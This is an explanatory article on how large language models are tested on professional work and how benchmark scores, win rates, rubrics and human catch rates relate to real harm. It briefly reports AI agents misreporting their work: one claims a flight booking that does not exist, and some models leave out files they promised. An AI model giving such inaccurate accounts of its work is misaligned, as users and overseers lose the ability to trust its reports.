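# How Well Large Language Models Do Work with Serious Consequences, and Who Can Tell

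## What does it mean to test a model on work with serious consequences?

Large language models are computer systems trained on very large amounts of text to produce text of their own, such as answers to questions, letters, program code and instructions for other software. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on them. Lawyers use them to draft filings, doctors to write up consultations and suggest diagnoses, programmers to write software, and analysts to go through company accounts. Many patients and litigants ask a model instead of a professional. Mistakes in this work can lose people their money, liberty or health, so anyone who relies on the answers needs to know how often the models are right and whether anybody would notice when they are wrong.

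Companies, universities and independent research groups test the models, and their results look contradictory. The same model may match professionals on one test and fail nearly every task on another. Some of the disagreement arises because tests measure different things under the same name.

### Terms

A *model* is the trained system by itself, which takes in a question and returns text. One example is Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. An *agent* is a model that works through a task in steps with tools such as a web browser, a file system or a code editor, using the result of each step in the next. The entrepreneurship professor who writes the newsletter One Useful Thing gave Fable 5.2 one instruction, to launch a business that would make at least $20,000 in a year. Working as an agent, the model screened 22 business ideas and went through the public agendas of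 201 city and county governments to produce the first issues of a bulletin for equipment sales reps.

The *scaffold* (engineers also call it a harness) is the software around a model that turns it into an agent. It consists of the instructions, the tools, and the loop that runs a command and passes the result back. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, is a scaffold. A test of an agent covers the scaffold and the model together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out, so one model can earn different scores in different scaffolds.

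A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule. SWE-bench Verified, for example, consists of problem reports from popular Python software projects, and a solution is correct if the failing tests now pass and the tests that passed before still do. The scoring rule matters as much as the tasks. Anthropic's engineers describe an agent that ends its work by saying it has booked a flight. A grader who reads only that message will mark the task a success, but checking the airline's database may reveal that there is no reservation.

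An *expert trial* is a study with qualified people as participants. They may do the same tasks as the model, or do them with and without its help. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. The researchers randomly chose which physicians could use a language model in addition to the usual reference works.

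A *human baseline* is the measured performance of people on the same tasks. Without one, it is hard to tell whether a model's score of 50% is bad. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) timed skilled professionals, who had about five years' experience on average, over more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. On the longer sets of tasks, they succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts (51%).

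Researchers also disagree about which people to compare models with. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, which suits a question about general ability but would be close to useless for one about tax law. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgment in AI research, recruited 24 researchers from places like OpenAI and Oxford, paid them to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand, barred them from using AI to design experiments, and counted only the best attempt on each task. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether a model can build software agents for a simulated business user, has a baseline of two people per task who were free to use Claude Code, so its "human" scores are scores of people working with a model. A claim that a model is "better than humans" could refer to any of these groups.

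### Can the model do it, how often, and does it help?

It is easiest to show that a model can do a task at all, because one success is enough. This matters to developers who want to know what is newly possible and to people who can easily discard the failures. A programmer with a reliable automatic test, for example, may let a model try ten times.

An agent's chance of succeeding at least once in several attempts can be much higher than its chance of succeeding every time. If an agent succeeds on 75% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in three attempts is about 98%, while its chance of three successes is 0.75³, or about 42%. Over ten attempts, the first figure is almost 100% and the second is under 6%. The second figure matters more to someone filing ten court documents, because every one of them has to be right.

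Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models five times on every task in two agent benchmarks, and repeated the tasks with reworded instructions and deliberately broken tools. They measured consistency, among other things. If an agent succeeds on a share *p* of its attempts at a task, its consistency is (2*p* − 1)², which is 1 when it always succeeds or always fails and 0 when it succeeds half the time. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time gets 0.25. Accuracy rose a good deal over 24 months of model releases, but overall reliability, which also includes sensitivity to wording and how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results, rose only a little. The study covers two benchmarks with one scaffold for each, so agents might be more reliable in other set-ups. Still, it illustrates that an average score leaves out whether failures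 come in predictable places, which is what a user most needs to know.

The third question is whether people get better results when they use the model. Often they haven't, even when the answers to the other two questions were favorable. In the trial with 50 physicians, those with the model had a median score of 76% and those without it 74%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The model working alone scored 16 percentage points above the unaided group. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) found a much wider gap among laypeople. The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, while members of the public who consulted them did so in fewer than 34.5%. Both studies used models that are now old, but testing the models alone could not have revealed the gap between their scores and their users' results.

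### From exam questions to professional work

In early 2023 the usual evidence for a model's professional ability was an exam score. *Performance of ChatGPT on USMLE* (Kung, Cheatham and colleagues, 2023) reported that ChatGPT, without any special training, performed at or near the pass mark on all three parts of the United States Medical Licensing Exam. A month later OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave GPT-4's score on a simulated bar exam as 298 out of 400, around the 90th percentile of test-takers. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored at about the 10th. These results are now out of date. In *Benchmark bickering*, Kucharski notes that OpenEvidence, a medical AI company, has since announced a score of 100% on the medical licensing exam. He asks whether people would have taken a bad score as a sign of a weakness in the tool or of an unrepresentative exam.

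*Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) traced GPT-4's 90th-percentile result to a comparison with people who took the exam in February, many of whom were retaking it after failing in July. Compared with July test-takers, Martínez estimated, GPT-4 scored below the 69th percentile overall and at about the 48th on the essays, the part of the exam most like a lawyer's daily work. Compared with only those who passed, who were lawyers or soon would be, the estimates were the 48th percentile overall and the 15th on the essays.

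Correcting the percentile doesn't settle what you can learn about a model from an exam. A licensing board infers from a good score that a candidate has other skills too, because people who know that much law or medicine have generally picked them up. Nobody had shown that this inference works for a model. AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, written within weeks of GPT-4's release, argued that professional exams give too much weight to subject knowledge, which language models are good at, and too little to practical skill. It also raised the suspicion that some test questions were in the training data, because GPT-4 had solved ten out of ten easy programming problems from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. (This worry probably doesn't apply to the bar exam, for which OpenAI seems to have used fresh questions.) Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large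 Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, argued that a medical benchmark measures progress only if it captures the real task it stands for.

Bean and colleagues compared models' scores on exam questions with the scores people achieved when using those models to work through scenarios about the same medical conditions. The two sets of scores were largely uncorrelated. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20% on the scenarios.

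From 2025 on, test designers turned to the kinds of work professionals hand in, such as reports, spreadsheets and slide decks. The best known of these benchmarks is *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), in which experts compare a model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. This is much closer to a job than multiple choice, but it is still limited because a benchmark that people can run repeatedly needs clean, self-contained tasks. In *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), a staff member at the research group Epoch AI took three tasks from the group's own work and spent 30 to 60 minutes on each trying to get agents to do it. None of the results was usable, although models at the time had already reached parity with experts on GDPval.

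### A formula for expected harm

Suppose a model does a task, and then a person reads the result before anyone acts on it. Harm needs two failures: the model makes an error, and the reader misses it. Call the share of errors that the reader finds the *catch rate*. A simple estimate is then:

expected harm per task = (1 − success rate) × (1 − catch rate) × cost of an uncaught error

Engineers have long defined risk as probability times severity, and Rabanser and colleagues apply that definition to agents. The middle factor accounts for the reader. The example below uses made-up numbers for 1,000 tasks.

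| Success rate | Catch rate | Errors made | Errors caught | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 20% | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| 90% | 80% | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| 90% | 0% (nobody checks) | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The worse model leaves half as many uncaught errors as the better one if a competent person checks its work and the better model's reader catches only 20% of errors. With that weaker reader, a model would need a success rate of 97.5% to get down to 20 uncaught errors. The last row shows what happens when an agent acts by itself. This is why Rabanser and colleagues say that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system.

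Benchmark scores estimate only one term in the formula, the success rate. The harm from an uncaught error depends on the field of work. A clumsy sentence in a newsletter is embarrassing, while a wrong dose can kill. The catch rate, which benchmarks seldom report, depends mostly on the reader's expertise.

The share of errors that reviewers catch varies widely between studies. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the errors planted in AI-drafted messages to patients. *For the record*, a review of speech recognition tools, reports that clinicians who reviewed notes made with such tools reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. If those percentages count the same errors before and after, the clinicians caught close to 88% of them. They may have caught more because they had been present for what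 the notes described.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment with mammograms that shows the effect of experience. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 images alongside suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was correct, both inexperienced and very experienced readers gave the right rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced readers were right 19.8% of the time and very experienced readers 45.5%. The exact figures won't carry over to a clinic, because the AI was simulated and was wrong far more often than a commercial product would be, but the gap between the two groups probably will.

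Checking isn't free either. It pays for itself only when

(1 − success rate) × catch rate × cost of an uncaught error > cost of the check

*Counting the Bandages* (2026), a study of AI reviewers, gives the example of a short brief on the accounts of three companies. Checking every line takes 27 minutes, and a missed error wastes 10 hours, or 600 minutes. Assuming that a full check finds the error, checking is worthwhile only if the chance of an error in the draft exceeds 27/600, or 4.5%. A better model can therefore make it rational to stop checking. But if a missed error wastes 1,000 hours, the threshold falls to 0.045%, and a careful reader should keep checking the work of nearly any model.

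Checking a model's work can take a large fraction of the time needed to do the work itself. On GDPval's tasks, experts needed an average of 109 minutes to review a model's deliverable and 404 minutes to do the job. The professor behind One Useful Thing spent less than an hour getting Fable 5.2 to produce a 182-page original research paper, which no human has fully checked. Omissions are even harder to check. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), on legal AI, notes that a lawyer can look up a suspicious citation, but nothing in a draft points to a controlling case that it leaves out. The lawyer can find that case only by doing the research again, so the model saves no time.

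The formula also treats its terms as independent, and they usually aren't. People stop checking when the answers are usually right, so a higher success rate may lower the catch rate. The first ten mammograms were meant to produce this effect. Difficulty may also lower the catch rate, since *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more readily to outputs that are harder to verify.

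Errors also tend to be more common on tasks where they cost more. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 tasks are routine, with a 2% failure rate and a cost of $100 per uncaught error, and that the other 100 are difficult, with a 32% failure rate and a cost of $10,000. The model makes 18 + 32 = 50 errors, so its success rate is still 95%. Averaged over all 1,000 tasks, the cost of an uncaught error is $1,090. With a 20% catch rate, the formula applied to the averages predicts 0.05 × 0.8 × $1,090, or $43.60 per task and $43,600 in total. Applied to the two groups separately, it gives 0.8 × (18 × $100 + 32 × $10,000), or $257,440, which is nearly six times as much. Almost all of that comes from the difficult tasks, whose higher failure rate is not visible in a single success rate for the whole set.

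## How is a benchmark of professional work built and scored?

The designers of a benchmark have to choose the tasks and decide what counts as success. Exams made this easy, because a licensing board had already written the questions and the answer key. A legal memo or a sales forecast has no answer key, so designers usually rely on experts in one of two ways. Experts may compare the model's work with another expert's, as in OpenAI's GDPval, or they may write a list of criteria against which the work is checked, as in PRBench, from the data company Scale AI.

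### Choosing the tasks

Patwardhan and colleagues, who presented GDPval at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, chose occupations for their importance to the US economy rather than their difficulty for models. They took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of GDP, including finance, health care, government and manufacturing. In each sector, they looked for the five occupations with the highest total wages among those that consist mainly of computer work. To identify computer work, they had GPT-4o label every task in the US Department of Labor's list for each occupation as digital or not. They kept an occupation if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, giving more weight to important and frequent tasks. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

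GDPval selected which work to include based on wages, without considering how much damage a mistake could do. It therefore covers a lot of serious work but is not specifically a test of it.

The researchers then recruited people from these occupations to write the tasks. Applicants needed at least four years' experience (the average was 14) and had to pass a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz. Fewer than 10% got in. Each task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and the deliverable the expert produced in response. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, a page from a company that tests models independently, shows a task for audio technicians. A touring band has five members with different microphones and monitors, and the technician must draw a one-page stage plot with numbered lists of inputs and outputs, so that each venue can set up before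 the band arrives.

The benchmark has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation, and the median task takes an expert about four hours. A general reviewer checked that each task met the project's requirements. Someone from the same occupation then checked that it was typical and that a colleague could do it with the materials supplied. A third reviewer sent it back for changes until it was good enough. Each task got at least three human reviews, and the average was five.

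The benchmark covers only part of the work done in its 44 occupations. The researchers left out work that needs confidential data, proprietary software, conversations with other people or a lot of unwritten knowledge. They published 220 tasks, five per occupation, and calculated the main results from these. The published tasks involve 26 of the 41 general work activities in the government's database, but only 208 (14%) of the 1,470 specific tasks listed for the occupations.

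### Blind comparison, and the 2025 results

For each of the 220 tasks, graders from the same occupation received the request, the reference files and the unlabeled deliverables, then ranked the deliverables and explained their rankings. Each comparison took over an hour. Every model did every task three times, and three graders judged each attempt, for a total of 220 × 3 × 3 = 1,980 verdicts per model. At an hour each, one expert would need about a year of full-time work to give them all, or less if graders ranked several deliverables together. OpenAI also trained an automated grader to save money, and it agreed with the experts 66% of the time.

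The comparison wasn't perfectly blind. Claude's documents often used the first person, OpenAI's models often used em dashes, and Grok sometimes referred to itself as Grok. The researchers removed model names from the filenames but didn't change the writing style, so some graders may have guessed which deliverable came from a machine.

Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the seven models in the 2025 study, with graders rating 47.6% of its deliverables as good as or better than the expert's. The 2025 preprint described this as "just over half" of tasks, which the conference version corrected to "just under half". The win rates in the paper's cost analysis were 39.0% for GPT-5, 35.2% for o3, 29.1% for o4-mini and 12.5% for GPT-4o. These models are old, but the 2025 study is still the best documented.

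When graders preferred the human's work, the most common reason was that the model had not fully followed the instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 left out a requested file in 6% to 8% of samples, sometimes despite a promise in the response to include it. GPT-5 omitted required content in 5.4% of samples and made formatting errors in another 5%. Factual errors came up in only 2% to 3% of samples.

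That last figure counts the deliverables for which graders gave a factual error as a reason, not all the deliverables that contained one. Reviewers spent far less time on a deliverable than it takes to produce one, so they can't have found every wrong number. The labels also don't explain most losses. Claude Opus 4.1 lost 52.4% of its comparisons, but all seven kinds of failure in the paper's breakdown add up to less than 15% of its samples. In the other losses, the grader's reason was unclear or the human's work was simply better.

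The win rate counts every loss equally, but for serious work it matters more how bad the losing deliverables were. The researchers asked other experts to rate GPT-5's. About 3% of the ratings were "catastrophic", which covers errors such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. About 26% were "bad", meaning unfit for use, and nearly half were acceptable but weaker than the human's version. In the remaining 23%, the new expert disagreed with the original verdict and preferred the model's work. If GPT-5 lost about 60% of its comparisons, almost 2 in every 100 of its deliverables were catastrophic and about 16 were bad.

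Two experiments in the paper show how much the score depends on the set-up. In one, the researchers cut the requests to 42% of their original length by removing hints such as where in the files to find the data, how to approach the problem and what format to use. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the context. This matters because requests at work are often vaguer than the original ones, 89% of which graders rated as well specified. The researchers tested only GPT-5 on the shortened requests, so the experiment doesn't show how much the same vagueness would have hurt a professional new to the job.

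In the other experiment, the researchers told GPT-5 to convert its files to images and inspect them before handing them in, and they improved its scaffold a little. These changes eliminated the black squares that had disfigured more than half of its PDFs and raised the win rate by about 5 percentage points, without changing the model itself. Letting GPT-5 reason for longer made a difference of up to 6.1 points.

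### How to read a win rate

A win rate of 50% means that a model's work beats one professional's work about as often as it loses to it, not that the model gets half of its tasks right. Both deliverables might be excellent, or both might contain the same mistake.

How ties are counted can change a model's win rate a lot. Suppose a model wins 40 of 100 comparisons, ties 20 and loses 40. Its win rate is 40% if only wins count, 60% if ties are added, and 50% if each tie counts as half a win. Epoch AI notes that the public GDPval leaderboard gives one figure for wins and another for wins plus ties. The 47.6% for Claude Opus 4.1 includes ties. The 39.0% for GPT-5 comes from a calculation that defines a win as a deliverable rated better than the human's, which would leave ties out, so you can't simply subtract one figure from the other.

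Then there is sampling error. If 220 tasks each yield one independent verdict and the true win rate is near 50%, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 220) = 0.066

or plus or minus 6.6 percentage points. With a margin like that, a measured 47.6% is compatible with anything from 41% to 54%, and it would be impossible to tell whether the model was slightly worse than the professionals or slightly better.

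GDPval's nine verdicts per task reduce the margin of error, but by less than nine independent verdicts would, because verdicts on the same task share its difficulty and its human competitor. If all 1,980 verdicts were independent, the margin would be 2.2 points. A standard correction divides the number of verdicts by 1 + 8ρ, where ρ is the correlation between two verdicts on the same task. With ρ = 0.3, a value chosen only for illustration, the 1,980 verdicts are equivalent to about 580 independent ones, and the margin is 4.1 points. With ρ = 1, the margin is 6.6 points, the same as with one verdict per task. Repeated attempts average out chance variation in the model's output, and additional graders average out individual taste, but only new tasks can show how the model does on other work.

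This problem is worse for results on a single occupation. Each occupation has only five open tasks. Even if the 45 verdicts on them were fully independent, the margin of error would be about 15 points, and because they are not, the real margin is wider. The paper's charts by occupation can suggest where a model is very weak, but not much else.

Graders also disagree with each other. Patwardhan and colleagues scored each verdict as 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if they preferred the human's and 0.5 for a tie, and defined the agreement between two graders as 1 minus the difference between their scores. Agreement averaged 70.8%. Graders who tossed coins would average 50%, so the experts were about two fifths of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

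A simple model can estimate how much grading errors distort a win rate. Assume that one deliverable is always better, with no ties, and that each grader independently identifies it with probability *q*. Two graders then agree with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)², so agreement of 71% implies that *q* is about 82%. Grading errors pull a win rate toward 50%. If a model's work were truly better on 30% of tasks, graders would prefer it on about 0.3 × 0.82 + 0.7 × 0.18, or 37%, of them. Averaging over more graders would make the 37% steadier but wouldn't bring it closer to 30%. Taking the majority verdict of three graders on each task would, because the majority would be right about 92% of the time. These assumptions are crude. Agreement was higher for weak models, whose work is easier to tell from a professional's, and on some tasks there is probably no fact about which version is better.

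Whether a given win rate is useful depends on how long checking takes. In one scenario in the paper, a professional asks a model for a draft, reviews it, and does the whole task alone if the draft isn't good enough. With 109 minutes for the review and 404 for the task, the expected time, apart from the few minutes that the model needs, is

109 + (1 − win rate) × 404 minutes

The professional saves time only if the win rate is above 109/404, or 27%. At GPT-5's 39%, the whole process is 1.12 times as fast as working alone. At GPT-4o's 12.5%, it is slower. GPT-5 alone finishes a task about 90 times as fast as the expert, but reviewing drafts and redoing bad ones uses up almost all of the time saved. The calculation assumes that the reviewer always recognizes a bad draft, and the authors acknowledge that it leaves out the harm from catastrophic mistakes.

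### Scoring with a rubric

A comparison shows which answer people prefer, but not clearly what was missing. To find that out, test designers have experts write down in advance what a good answer must contain. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) did this for 600 finance questions and 500 legal ones. It recruited 182 professionals to contribute questions that they, their colleagues or their clients would really ask. The legal contributors all had a law degree, and the finance contributors had a master's degree, a chartered financial analyst (CFA) qualification or at least six years' experience. In about 30% of cases, the contributor asked the final question after a conversation of several turns with a model.

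For each question, the same expert then wrote 10 to 30 yes-or-no criteria, each checking one thing. One finance question is about how a bank can keep enough easily sold assets to meet its legal minimum after a bond market shock, without a forced sale. An answer gets 10 points for defining the liquidity ratio correctly, 10 for naming at least three numerical warning signs, and 7 for recommending secured borrowing arranged in advance.

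Weights run from −10 to +10. Criteria worth +8 to +10 are essential, and those worth +1 to +3 are optional extras. Negative criteria describe things that a good answer avoids, from irrelevant tangents at −1 to harmful or unethical advice at −10. A second expert reviewed each rubric, and independent experts later judged 93.9% of the criteria to be valid. An AI judge marks each criterion as present or absent, and the score is

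score = points earned, including negative ones ÷ total of the positive points

A made-up rubric has four positive criteria worth 10, 8, 6 and 4 points, 28 in total, and one criterion worth −8 points for harmful advice.

| Answer | Points earned | Rubric score | Full pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets all four criteria | 28 | 1.00 | Yes |
| Misses the 10-point criterion | 18 | 0.64 | No |
| Misses the 10-point criterion and gives harmful advice | 10 | 0.36 | No |
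| Meets all four criteria but gives harmful advice | 20 | 0.71 | No |

In the last row, a thorough answer with harmful advice scores higher than a harmless answer that lacks one essential point, because good material can make up for bad in the score. Whether that ranking is right depends on the case, but the other 28 points don't undo the harm to someone who acts on the bad advice.

Scores also depend on the choice of formula. To compare types of criteria, PRBench has an alternative formula that adds the size of the worst possible penalty to both the top and the bottom of the fraction. Under that formula, the answers in the second and third rows score 26/36 = 0.72 and 18/36 = 0.50 instead of 0.64 and 0.36. Rubric scores from benchmarks with different formulas therefore aren't comparable.

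In the 2025 study, 20 models answered PRBench's questions. The best scores were 0.51 in finance and 0.50 in law. The researchers also picked out a "hard" half, made up of the questions on which the 20 models had done worst. The best scores on that half, from GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro, were 0.39 in finance and 0.37 in law. A score of 0.39 means that the average answer earned 39% of the available points after deductions, not that the model answered 39% of the questions correctly.

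The models did relatively well at following instructions and giving practical advice. They did worse at showing their work so that another professional could check it, and they sometimes reached the right conclusion through incomplete reasoning. This is a serious weakness for a reader who has to catch errors. Models with similar total scores can also have very different abilities. GPT-5 met 64% of one group of criteria about international corporate tax, while Grok 4 met 16%.

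Rubrics make grading more consistent, but experts still disagree, even on a question as narrow as whether an answer contains a particular point. Scale AI's *Professional Reasoning Benchmark* (PRBench) page reports that two human experts gave the same verdict on a criterion 79.6% of the time, so they disagreed about one time in five. Because there are only two possible verdicts, they would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the graders achieved, and for PRBench's experts it was 0.589. The two figures are consistent with chance agreement of about 50%, because (0.796 − 0.504) / (1 − 0.504) = 0.589.

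### Full pass

Some work is useful only if all of it is right. A contract summary that gets eleven clauses right but misstates the liability cap is a bad summary. Full-pass scoring counts an answer as a success only if it meets every criterion, so it is much stricter than averaging the share of criteria met.

Suppose a rubric has 17 criteria, the median for PRBench's legal questions, and a model meets each one 95% of the time, independently of the others. It will meet all 17 in 0.95¹⁷, or 42%, of its answers. To meet all 17 in 90% of its answers, it would have to meet each criterion 99.4% of the time.

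*GDP.pdf* (Garre, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for comparing the two measures. It has 100 questions from ten professional fields, each about a real PDF document such as a lease, an insurance policy or a floor plan. In one question, a model has to list the first five companies to offer paid bereavement leave. The answer is in a long table, but a footnote changes Mastercard's date, which takes the company out of the first five. Most models ignored the footnote.

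Artificial Analysis' *GDP.pdf Benchmark* gives an example of a near miss. The task was to identify which subtypes of a connective-tissue disorder are linked to mutations in a certain gene and explain how they differ. Gemini 3.5 Flash correctly named the main subtype, the mechanism, the typical symptoms and the pattern of inheritance, but it also listed a neighboring syndrome as a separate subtype. Its answer failed even though it met 10 of the 11 criteria.

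Surge AI, the company behind GDP.pdf, published both measures for 11 models, and five of them are enough to see the pattern.

| Model | Average share of criteria met | Full passes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76.8% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.9% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.1% | 17% |
| Grok 4.3 | 57.0% | 8% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 51.0% | 2% |

A reader of only the middle column would think that these models do half to three quarters of the job, while the right-hand column alone makes them look nearly useless. The best model has since reached 35% on the right-hand measure. The gaps between models also differ by column. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are less than 4 points apart on criteria met, but GPT-5.5 gets everything right about 1.5 times as often.

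The full-pass rates are low, but higher than they would be if models met each criterion independently. GDP.pdf has 1,275 criteria for 100 tasks, or about 13 per task. A model that met each criterion independently 76.8% of the time would pass only about 3% of tasks, but GPT-5.5 passed 25%. Its failures must therefore be clustered, so that it handles some documents perfectly and misses several criteria on others. This makes it more useful than it would be if its failures were independent, provided that somebody can tell in advance which documents it will handle perfectly.

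GDP.pdf is deliberately difficult. The researchers included a question only if at least two leading models had made a major error on it, and they warn that the pass rates apply to questions selected this way, not to document work in general. *GDP.xlsx* (2026), a similar benchmark for spreadsheets, also started from workflows in which leading models had failed. GDPval had no such filter. *GDP.xlsx* also differs from GDPval in that its judge grades only the agent's final message and ignores any files the agent creates. Badly formatted slides, which lost models many comparisons in GDPval, therefore don't affect the score.

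Full pass treats every criterion as essential, so an answer that lacks an optional extra fails alongside one that invents a clause. It would make little sense on PRBench's complete rubrics, which deliberately include nice-to-have details. It is also very sensitive to grading mistakes. If a grader has an independent 5% chance of wrongly rejecting each criterion, a perfect answer has a 42% chance of passing a rubric with 17 criteria. A low full-pass rate can come from careless models, overlong rubrics or noisy graders, and the rate alone isn't enough to tell which.

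Some designers combine the approaches. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a test of agents that work in simulated office software. An agent's score is the share of its objectives that it completes, or zero if it breaks any guardrail, a condition that was met at the start and had to stay met. A similar rule would give zero to both answers with harmful advice in the made-up rubric above and leave the harmless one at 0.64. Such a rule seems better suited to serious work than either a plain average or a full pass, although somebody still has to decide which mistakes should reduce a score to zero.

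### Elo ratings

Many leaderboards give neither a percentage of tasks nor a share of points, but a number like 1830. This is an Elo rating, a system that comes from chess. The judges compare the work of two models at a time, and a model gains more for beating a strong opponent than for beating a weak one. On the usual scale, if model A is rated *d* points above model B, A should win a share of their comparisons equal to

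1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A difference of 0 gives 50%, 100 points give 64%, and 400 points give 91%.

Artificial Analysis publishes Elo ratings based on GDPval's 220 open tasks. A panel of AI judges compares models' deliverables with each other, and the company sets the ratings relative to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which it fixes at 1600. Claude Opus 5.5 has the highest rating, 1866, so it should win about 82% of comparisons with the DeepSeek model. Claude Fable 5.2 is 36 points lower than Opus 5.5, at 1830, so Opus 5.5 should win about 55% of comparisons with it. Each rating has a margin of about 26 points either way, so the order of these two models could easily be reversed.

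The ratings can also depend on the settings used to calculate them. In classic Elo, the operator chooses how far a single result moves a rating. The University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) reports that researchers tested several ranking methods and found that Elo rankings varied a lot with such settings. The related Bradley–Terry method has no settings for the user to adjust.

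Even a perfectly calculated Elo rating would not show whether a model is good enough for the job. Only differences between ratings have meaning. If Artificial Analysis had fixed the DeepSeek model at 1000 instead of 1600, every rating would be 600 points lower and every predicted win rate would be the same. The pool also includes no professionals, although GDPval's human deliverables could in principle be added to it. If every model overlooked the same exclusion in an insurance policy, the one with the clearest layout might still rank first.

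## How well do current models do professional work, and why do the scores differ?

When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it announced a score of 84.9% on GDPval, a benchmark that Patwardhan and colleagues built from the work of 44 occupations. That score suggested the model could match most professionals, but its results on other tests were much lower. By July it had passed 24.0% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, answered 25% of the questions in GDP.pdf fully correctly, and completed 6.3% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index as well as a professional would.

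Newer models score higher, but their results are just as far apart.

| Benchmark | Recent results | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | GPT-5.5: 84.9% (April 2026) | Share of deliverables that graders rate at least as good as a professional's |
| GDPval v2 (OpenAI, internal) | GPT-6.2 Astra: 6.2 points above GPT-6 Astra (November 2026) | Performance on longer projects |
| Remote Labor Index | Claude Fable 5: 15.8% or 16.1% (July 2026). Best at launch: 2.5% (October 2025) | Share of freelance projects done at least as well as the freelancer did them |
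| Agents' Last Exam, full passes | GPT-5.5: 24.0%, Claude Fable 5: 22.0% (June 2026) | Share of tasks passed |
| Agents' Last Exam, partial credit | GPT-6.2 Astra: 5.5 points above Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | Average credit per task |
| AA-Briefcase | Claude Fable 5.1: 1662, GPT-6 Astra: 1562 (September 2026) | Rating relative to other models |
| GDPx | GPT-6.2 Astra: 19.3%, Claude Fable 5.2: 16.4% (November 26, 2026). Best at launch: 12.0% (November 2) | Success rate, averaged over 11 fields |
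| Epoch AI's own work | Claude Fable 5.2: 82%, GPT-6.2 Astra: 65% (November 17, 2026) | Share of the requirements for staff work that the model meets |

### What the tests consist of

GDPval's tasks are self-contained assignments that take an expert about four hours. The 84.9% probably counts ties as wins, as the 47.6% for Claude Opus 4.1 did in September 2025. If so, the top score rose by at least 37 points in seven months. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since built GDPval v2 from projects in consulting, finance and design to see how its models handle longer assignments. GPT-6.2 Astra's gain of 6.2 points over its predecessor is hard to interpret without the actual scores, since going from 30% to 36% is very different from going from 90% to 96%. Outsiders also can't run the test on other companies' models.

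The Remote Labor Index, developed by Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, has 240 projects from the freelance market in 23 fields, including architecture, video and data analysis. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* puts them at more than 6,000 hours of work worth over $140,000. According to Scale AI, the median project takes a professional about 11.5 hours and pays $200. Some very long projects raise the mean to 28.9 hours. In one project, the agent has to redesign an engagement ring with a marquise-cut stone instead of an emerald-cut one, and deliver a 3D model and realistic pictures in rose and yellow gold. In another, it has to make a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company from only a recorded voiceover. Human evaluators compare the agent's files with the professional's.

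The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports results equivalent to 6 successful projects out of 240 for the best agent at launch, 15 for GPT-5.5, 20 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 38 for Claude Fable 5. The last figure is 15.8%, with a margin of error of about 4.6 percentage points. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, gives the July score as 16.1%. No whole number of successes out of 240 produces that percentage, so it must come from a slightly different count.

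The researchers changed the scaffold along with the models, so better models can't account for the whole rise. They gave each agent up to 24 hours per project, a powerful graphics processor when it needed one, and a virtual desktop with more than 30 professional applications. They also added a second agent to criticize the work until it was good enough or the money ran out. The fairest estimate of what a better model contributes is probably the difference between Opus 4.8 (8.3%) and Fable 5 (15.8%), because both used the new scaffold. Even there, the budget per project was $50 for Opus 4.8 and $150 for Fable 5, which needed more to finish because its tokens cost more. If Fable 5 had spent all $150 on every project, each successful one would have cost about $950. That is an upper limit, because most projects finished below the cap, but it doesn't include the time someone would need to find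 the 38 successful projects.

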